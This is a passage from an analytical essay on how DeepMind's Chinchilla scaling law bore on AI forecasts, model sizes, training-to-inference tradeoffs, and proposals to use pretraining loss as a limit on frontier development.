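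That criterion is hard to apply here, though, because the old method levels off once text has run out, so even a slight improvement could pass. Christiano's stricter test, whether a new method reaches an old result with fewer resources, works better. For text, this means measuring how much less a new method needs to reach the same loss, and the reductions so far range from a factor of 1.5 to about 5.

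These savings also arrived as a gradualist would expect. Better filtering, repeated passes, code, stronger weight decay, averaged models and rephrasing came from different groups over several years, and most were old techniques that became worthwhile as text grew scarce relative to compute. Kim and colleagues' figure combines several of them, so no single idea accounts for it. Laboratories also didn't have many idle chips that a breakthrough could suddenly put to use, because they were still finding more text to train on.

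The case for a jump rests on how much data efficiency could still improve. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 9,000 times what a person takes in over 50 years by Nardo's estimate, and the known methods close only a small part of that gap. For a laboratory with enough chips to use it, a single discovery that made text 100 times as useful for training would be equivalent to having 10,000 times the compute. A lack of chips would have limited the gain in the early 2020s, but much more of it will be available at once if the discovery comes after several years in which compute has grown fourfold annually and the supply of text has barely grown.

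## Forecasts that Chinchilla changed or beat

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet, but other people had already made numerical, dated forecasts of AI progress when Chinchilla appeared. Chinchilla's exam scores beat a forecast for the following year. Its scaling law made training more efficient, yet it led to a later date in the best-known forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

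### A 2023 forecast beaten in 2022

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave their predictions as probability distributions, and the most accurate entrants shared $5,000 per test. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt compared the first predictions with the results.

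| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.6% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Chinchilla set the MMLU record. The Chinchilla paper quotes the average predictions of 73 forecasters for June 2022 and June 2023, and Hoffmann and colleagues call it remarkable that the model beat the later one, which was 63.4%. The forecasting contest had stayed open until the end of September 2021, so Chinchilla passed the score predicted for 21 months later within about six months.

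The new split between parameters and text explains only part of this. Gopher was undertrained, but it scored 60.0% on MMLU in December 2021, already above the forecast for June 2022. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%, so about two thirds of the rise from GPT-3 to Chinchilla came before DeepMind corrected the split, with only about 60% more compute. The miss on MATH was much larger and had nothing to do with Chinchilla. It came from Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM with extra training on mathematical text, and PaLM did not follow the new rule.

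### Bad forecasters or a jump in progress

Steinhardt asked whether progress had really been surprising or the forecasters had just done badly. The average payout was only about $20 per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution anyone could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put a 40% chance on the MMLU result falling inside his 90% interval without this limit, and thought the same might be true of the crowd. The limit doesn't explain the error on MATH. Steinhardt had paid another group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast without the limit, and the 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of its prediction for 2026. Steinhardt concluded that progress had been surprising even after allowing for the contest's faults.

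But a result can surprise forecasters without breaking from a trend. One commenter suggested that the forecasters should have looked at how scores usually change after researchers introduce a test. On LAMBADA, for example, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters who had started from cases like this would have given large gains a higher probability. Records also change only when somebody publishes a result. Google released Minerva on the day the June 2022 forecasts came due, so a one-day delay would have made a terrible forecast for MATH much more accurate.

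Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.6 points on MMLU, but how large that gain looks depends on the trend used for comparison. The forecasters expected a rise of 6.3 points between June 2022 and June 2023, so by their forecast the gain was more than a year's progress in one step. By June 2023, GPT-4 had raised the record to 86.4%. At the average pace from GPT-3's score in August 2021 to the June 2023 record, 7.6 points is about four months of progress.

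Steinhardt's second review, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), compares several groups, which helps distinguish bad forecasting from unpredictable progress. GPT-4's MMLU score fell at the 66th percentile of the forecast Steinhardt had registered in July 2022. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters submitted new predictions a month later, and the result again fell far outside their range. Their median in July had been 72.5%, although Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva would already give 74.2%.

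Hypermind's second miss therefore looks like poor forecasting, since other people predicted the same rise with less information. The first miss is harder to judge, because Steinhardt and Metaculus made their successful forecasts just after Chinchilla and Minerva had shown how fast scores could rise, and there is no similarly good forecast from 2021 to show that anyone could have predicted Chinchilla's score.

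By then forecasters were also using Chinchilla's scaling law. Steinhardt estimated that training a model like PaLM by the new law would add four points on MATH, though he doubted that anyone would do it within the year. A version of GPT-4 then raised the record by 18 points. In his review, Steinhardt attributed about four of those points to the better scaling law, five to a larger model and eight to training on worked solutions. These figures are guesses, because OpenAI has published little about how it trained GPT-4.

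### Why a cheaper method delayed Biological Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 conversations, published a long forecast of transformative AI, usually called Biological Anchors. Its central method starts with an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs and assumes a transformative model would need about as much to run. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains the next steps. At about ten operations per parameter, such a model would have 10¹⁵ parameters, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. Cotra then used a scaling law to estimate that training it would take H × 10³⁰ FLOP, where H depends on how long the model must act before it learns how well it did. The forecast date is when somebody can afford that much compute.

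The number of parameters in this calculation comes from the brain, so a better training method can't reduce it. Under Chinchilla's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model of this size needs 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens. Training would take 6 × 10¹⁵ × 2 × 10¹⁶ = 1.2 × 10³² FLOP. That is over a hundred times Cotra's figure when H is 1, so the forecast date moves later.

Readers noticed this within days, in the comments on nostalgebraist's (2022) post *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The AI researcher Jacob Hilton pointed out that Cotra had assumed the required data would grow as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters, whereas DeepMind had found that it grows in proportion to N. For a model 100,000 times larger than those of the time, proportional growth requires ten times as much data (100,000^0.2 = 10). He thought this would delay the forecast by a few years for anyone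 who relied on this part of Cotra's report.

Another reader reran a copy of the model and found a much larger effect than Hilton's: the median compute requirement rose about 300-fold. Hilton had changed only the exponent, but this reader also raised the starting point, the data for a one-trillion-parameter model, from a median of about 160 billion points to the 21.2 trillion tokens DeepMind recommends. If compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, a tenfold increase in the requirement delays the forecast by about 20 months, and a 300-fold increase delays it by about four years.

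Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thought the Chinchilla result should shorten timelines overall, because developers could now reach any level of performance with less compute. nostalgebraist agreed about real timelines, unless text became scarce, but explained why Cotra's model implied longer ones. It estimates when developers will be able to afford a model that takes as much compute to run as a brain, regardless of how well models that take less compute perform by then. By that measure, Chinchilla was a step backwards from Gopher because it had a quarter of the parameters, even though it performed better.

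Kokotajlo suggested lowering the estimate of how many parameters a transformative model needs. Under Chinchilla's rule, compute grows with the square of model size, so a model 11 times smaller would cancel the hundredfold increase calculated above. This adjustment is plausible because the model that matches Gopher's loss with the least training compute is six times smaller than Gopher by the 2024 refit and 17 times smaller by the printed formula. But those ratios come from models thousands of times smaller than Cotra's, and nobody knows whether they would hold at the larger scale.

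The replies mostly argued that Chinchilla should change timelines less, in either direction. Hilton said it would shorten them by several years only if it represented several years of unexpected progress, and he didn't think it came close. The later refit supports him, putting the saving on Gopher at six to eight months of average progress. nostalgebraist found that Cotra's report had already given substantial weight to data growing in proportion to model size, or faster, so its readers had already allowed for part of Chinchilla's result.

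Another reader raised the more basic objection that a model the size of a brain need not be compute-optimal. Evolution was limited by skull size and a single lifetime of experience, so human brains might be far from the best combination of parameters and data for a machine. The reader argued that if finding a more efficient way to train models makes a forecast later, one should rely less on that forecast. This seems right to us about the parameter anchor, though it leaves open what to use instead.

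Nardo showed that Chinchilla can make the forecast date earlier or later, depending on which biological quantity is used as the threshold. On Nardo's trend lines for model size, developers would reach 10¹⁵ parameters in 2031 if they continued as before, but not until 2034 if they adopted Chinchilla's rule. If the threshold is instead the amount of data in two million years of human ancestry, which Nardo put at 146 trillion tokens, models would reach it in 2030 on the old trend and in 2027 under the new rule. The data from a single human life can't serve as the threshold, because GPT-3 had already trained on about 80 times as much without transforming the economy.

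The Biological Anchors forecast was too slow even without the Chinchilla correction. Its central date was in the 2050s, which "no longer seems plausible", according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls its premises impressively correct but its conclusion twenty years too late. Putting Chinchilla's law into the model without changing the number of parameters would have made the forecast date even later.

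### Nardo's eight revisions

Nardo's September 2022 report, written in six hours as a work trial for Epoch AI, lists eight ways Chinchilla might change forecasts, ranked by confidence.

| Confidence | Claim | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training text runs out sooner | Model size grows faster afterwards |
| 2 | AI masters data-rich tasks before data-poor ones | Changes the order of tasks |
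| 3 | Owners of private text gain an advantage | Changes who leads |
| 4 | Models learn patterns and do not merely memorize | No direct effect on dates |
| 5 | Existing methods leave an easy gain | Shorter timelines |
| 6 | The new law predicts higher loss at large scale | Perhaps longer timelines |
| 7 | Comparisons with biology change | Longer or shorter |
| 8 | Models could learn from much less text | Shorter timelines |

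The four claims Nardo trusted most have little bearing on when transformative AI will arrive. The claims that would change the expected date are at the bottom of Nardo's list, and some imply an earlier arrival while others imply a later one. The list therefore gives only weak grounds for changing a timeline.

Laboratories can get the easy gain only once. If compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, matching Gopher with half the compute brings a given result forward by about six months, and matching it with a quarter of the compute by about a year.

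The claim about data-rich tasks led Nardo to worry that AI might learn to do research on making AI more capable well before research on making it follow human intentions, because the literature on the first is many orders of magnitude larger. Nardo suggested collecting and expanding a dataset of alignment research to narrow the gap. Minerva's result on MATH shows that extra text from a field can help a great deal. Still, the two kinds of research use much the same programming and mathematics, so AI's abilities in them probably differ less than the number of papers would suggest.

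Nardo's argument about memorization is less convincing. A model that merely stored its text would need twice the parameters for twice the text, while a model that found patterns could need fewer. Nardo took Chinchilla's law as evidence of pattern-finding because it prescribes fewer parameters per token than the 2020 law. But under Chinchilla's law, parameters should still double whenever text doubles, as they would have to in a model that memorized.

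Near the start of the report, Nardo asks whether Chinchilla should shift people's expectations towards gradual or sudden takeoff, but he never answers. His eight claims are mostly about when AI will reach a given level, which tasks it will master first and who will build it. Any of these can move a forecast by several years without making the predicted takeoff more or less abrupt.

### Does the new law level off too soon?

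Chinchilla's law predicts higher loss than the 2020 law at very large scale. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* (2022), published two months after the Chinchilla paper, plotted the loss each law predicts for a given amount of compute. The table's values are calculated from the note's two formulas.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss under the 2020 law | Loss under Chinchilla's law |
|---|---|---|
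| 10²⁰ | 2.64 | 2.61 |
| 10²² | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.66 | 1.91 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.32 | 1.80 |
| 10²⁸ | 1.05 | 1.74 |
| 10³⁰ | 0.83 | 1.72 |

The 2020 scaling law has loss falling toward zero as compute grows, while Chinchilla's has it levelling off at 1.69. If the laws are extrapolated literally, a millionfold increase in compute from 10²⁴ FLOP would halve the loss under the 2020 law but lower it by only about a tenth under Chinchilla's.

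The comparison is weak mainly because the old curve can't keep falling towards zero, as Kaplan and colleagues had warned. Nobody should therefore have counted on the improvement that Chinchilla's law removed.

The two laws also describe different text, divided into tokens differently, so their losses aren't directly comparable. For Chinchilla's size and amount of training text, the 2020 formula gives a loss of 1.69, which happens to equal the floor in DeepMind's formula. For Gopher it gives 1.63, wrongly predicting that Gopher would do better. The floor is also uncertain. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted DeepMind's formula, the floor rose to 1.82, a change more than half as large as the total improvement the table shows for Chinchilla's law after 10²⁴ FLOP.

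Even a reliable loss floor would not limit what models can do. A commenter on the note cited a 2020 study that found similar floors for other kinds of data. In that study, models adapted to classification kept improving as their loss approached the floor. Chinchilla's lead over Gopher showed that small changes in loss can also matter a great deal in language models.

nostalgebraist had raised a better reason for caution in March. DeepMind's own curves bend slightly at the highest compute budgets, with each increase in compute helping less than the one before. He suspected that this was the start of a slower phase in which the amount of data limits progress. That concern doesn't depend on comparing the two laws, but it concerns loss, and forecasters were trying to predict what AI could do.

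Later forecasts have had mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions were close on four of five tests and 20 points too low on the other. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored a wider set of forecasts from late 2024 and 2025 and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much too little progress, AI experts had also expected too little, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

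## How language models have been trained since

In April 2022 the blogger 1a3orn predicted that nobody would build larger language models for at least a few years. DeepMind's projections implied that a model with 520 billion parameters would make sense only with 60 times Gopher's compute, and one with a trillion only with 200 times. 1a3orn thought such an increase in compute would have to wait until chips cost a tenth as much and Google decided to spend ten times more.

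Google released PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, in the same month as 1a3orn's prediction, but must have finished training it earlier. The prediction was mostly right about later dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. One of the largest with a published size is Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 66 times Gopher's compute. DeepMind's envelope estimate gives an optimal size of about 540 billion parameters for that much compute.

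Under Chinchilla's rule, a model with a trillion dense parameters is justified only at about 200 times Gopher's compute, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With budgets growing 4.1-fold a year, the largest runs would have reached that level in late 2025. Yet Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). So even some of the strongest models of 2026 were trained with too little compute to justify that size. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders can't check whether they followed the rule.

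The prediction fails for sparse models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. Most of the parameters therefore add little to the training compute. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is five times Gopher's compute and a fortieth of what 1a3orn expected a trillion parameters to require. Google had trained sparse models with more than a trillion parameters before Chinchilla, so the prediction only made sense for dense models.

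### The cost of running a model

1a3orn also expected smaller models to make language-model services at least three times cheaper to run at the same quality. Developers soon trained even smaller models, on more text, than Chinchilla's rule recommends. The rule leaves out what a company pays each time somebody uses a model. Sardana and Frankle added this cost to the calculation in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* and concluded that a developer expecting about a billion requests should train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends.

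Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes. If it trains on D tokens and then handles T tokens during its working life, the total compute is

6ND + 2NT.

The table applies this to models with the same predicted loss as Chinchilla, using Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the loss formula. Compute is in units of 10²³ FLOP.

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Total after 10 trillion tokens of use | Total after 100 trillion |
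|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 | 20 | 146 |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 42 | 6.2 | 16 | 106 |
| 35 billion | 3.7 trillion | 104 | 7.7 | 15 | 78 |
| 25 billion | 7.8 trillion | 310 | 12 | 17 | 62 |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 810 | 20 | 24 | 60 |

A model half Chinchilla's size needs 30% more training compute to match it, but then uses half as much compute for each token it processes. The smaller model uses less compute in total once it has processed about 2.6 trillion tokens in use, which is a billion requests of 2,600 tokens each, counting both question and answer. The more people use a model, the smaller it should be, but by this formula a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla however much text it was trained on.

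These figures count operations, not money. Chips usually do fewer useful operations per second when generating text than when training, which strengthens the case for small models. Sardana and Frankle also ran their analysis on real-world costs and reached the same conclusion.

The table also relies on the loss formula at ratios far from the optimum. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) tested whether scaling laws still work there. They fitted a law to five small runs, four at 20 tokens per parameter and one at 320, and used it to accurately predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. That run used 640 tokens per parameter, 32 times the usual ratio, and 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined.

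Gadre and colleagues also found that the avoidable loss falls at about the same rate with compute for any fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters. Overtraining therefore multiplies the compute needed for a given loss by roughly the same factor at every scale. If both exponents in the loss formula are one third, a model overtrained 32-fold needs about 2.6 times the training compute of a compute-optimal model with the same loss, and has between a quarter and a third as many parameters.

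### From LLaMA to Trinity

Meta used this reasoning when it released the first LLaMA models in February 2023. Its researchers pointed out that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens. LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of the parameters. The table gives token counts that the developers have published.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
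|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, smallest | 2023 | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 150 |
| LLaMA, largest | 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 |
| Llama 2, smallest | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Llama 2, largest | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Llama 3, smallest | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1, largest | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion active) | 15.5 trillion | 15 (480 per active parameter) |
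| Trinity Large | 2026 | 400 billion (13 billion active) | 17 trillion | 43 (1,300 per active parameter) |

The largest Llama model of each generation stayed within a factor of two of Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters, while the smallest far exceeded it. This makes sense because compute limits how much text a laboratory can train its largest model on, but a small model can train on the same text with a fraction of the compute.

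Meta overtrained the smallest Llama 3, which took more compute in training but saves compute in use. By the refitted formula, a compute-optimal model with the same loss would have had 34 billion parameters and needed less than a fifth of the training compute. Meta's model uses about a quarter as much compute per token, so its total compute becomes lower after it has processed about 11 trillion tokens in use. That isn't much for a model that anyone can download. These estimates are rough because the formula describes DeepMind's data rather than Meta's.

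Kimi K2 looks slightly undertrained if one counts all its parameters, but heavily overtrained if one counts only the active ones. Sparsity also reduces the compute needed to run the model, since each step uses only the active parameters, but all one trillion parameters still have to fit in memory.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

All of this concerns pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they have also trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's charts for o1 show that a hundredfold increase in the compute used for answering raised scores on a mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised them from about 33%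 to 66%.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that only OpenAI's progress sped up at first. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. Some people attribute this to AI coding agents, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was getting the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got earlier.

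A laboratory can still use Chinchilla's rule to get the lowest loss from its pretraining budget and to estimate how much extra compute a smaller model needs to match that loss. The rule doesn't cover how much compute to spend on reinforcement learning or how long a model should reason. Longer reasoning strengthens the case for smaller models. If answers become ten times longer, a model that would have handled 10 trillion tokens handles 100 trillion, and the size that needs the least total compute in the first table falls from 35 billion parameters to 20 billion. Reinforcement learning adds to the token total, because the model has to write out its attempts before they can be scored.

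### Loss as a measure of capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that how fast models get better at predicting data is key to understanding how AI advances. He wrote that most modern AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a large body of data. He published OpenAI's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 and proposed that all developers use perplexity, a form of loss, as a yardstick. They would agree on limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. He expected new transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be.

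OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, so they aren't comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94 on ordinary text. A loss of 0.70 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about one half. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, was fascinated by how well the losses track the performance people notice, and wished that OpenAI had plotted them against training compute. Without the compute figures, nobody outside OpenAI can use the losses to test a scaling law.

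Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling law and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objected that it leaves out reinforcement learning. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives his examples, which use Anthropic's internal capability score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same point with GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were also about equal.

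OpenAI's figures support Kaplan. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models became much more capable in that time, so nearly all the improvement must have come after pretraining, except in GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. Gadre and colleagues could predict average error on 17 tasks from the loss, but this is consistent with OpenAI's figures because their models used the same training data and had no reinforcement learning.

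Yudkowsky made a different complaint about OpenAI's graph, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Gwern Branwen had said something similar about the older GPT trend, and Pachocki's uncertainty about what lies below a loss of 0.70 supports both of them. Even if loss falls smoothly, people may be unable to predict what the next model can do.

Perplexity is also awkward to use as a limit. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word, which lowers its perplexity per token and would put it closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that this would be easy to adjust for. Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never writes the letter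 Z, which could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity.

Larsen and colleagues support a limit anyway, but they warn that it would create an algorithmic overhang, in which researchers keep finding better training methods that their companies can't fully use. If someone lifted or broke the limit, AI progress could quickly return close to its earlier trend. Companies would know about the methods they were holding back, unlike between 2020 and 2022, when laboratories left a better method unused because they hadn't discovered it.

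### The bend in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation group METR, reports that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began falling much faster in February 2026. The loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year since 2022 and then fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz reports doubts about the measurements, since OpenAI used little test data and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text. He still thinks the acceleration is probably real.

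This looks like the sign Carl Shulman proposed in 2021, a huge kink in a loss graph for programming. He named the test, but applying it here is our own step. Whether the kink passes depends on its cause, because he required a single discovery bigger than the transformer and excluded gains from more compute or data. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation under which it would fail. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ordinary improvements that had accumulated, and then used computing power it had previously been unable to use well. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If it is right, the loss bent sharply because many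 small improvements reached the same model at once.
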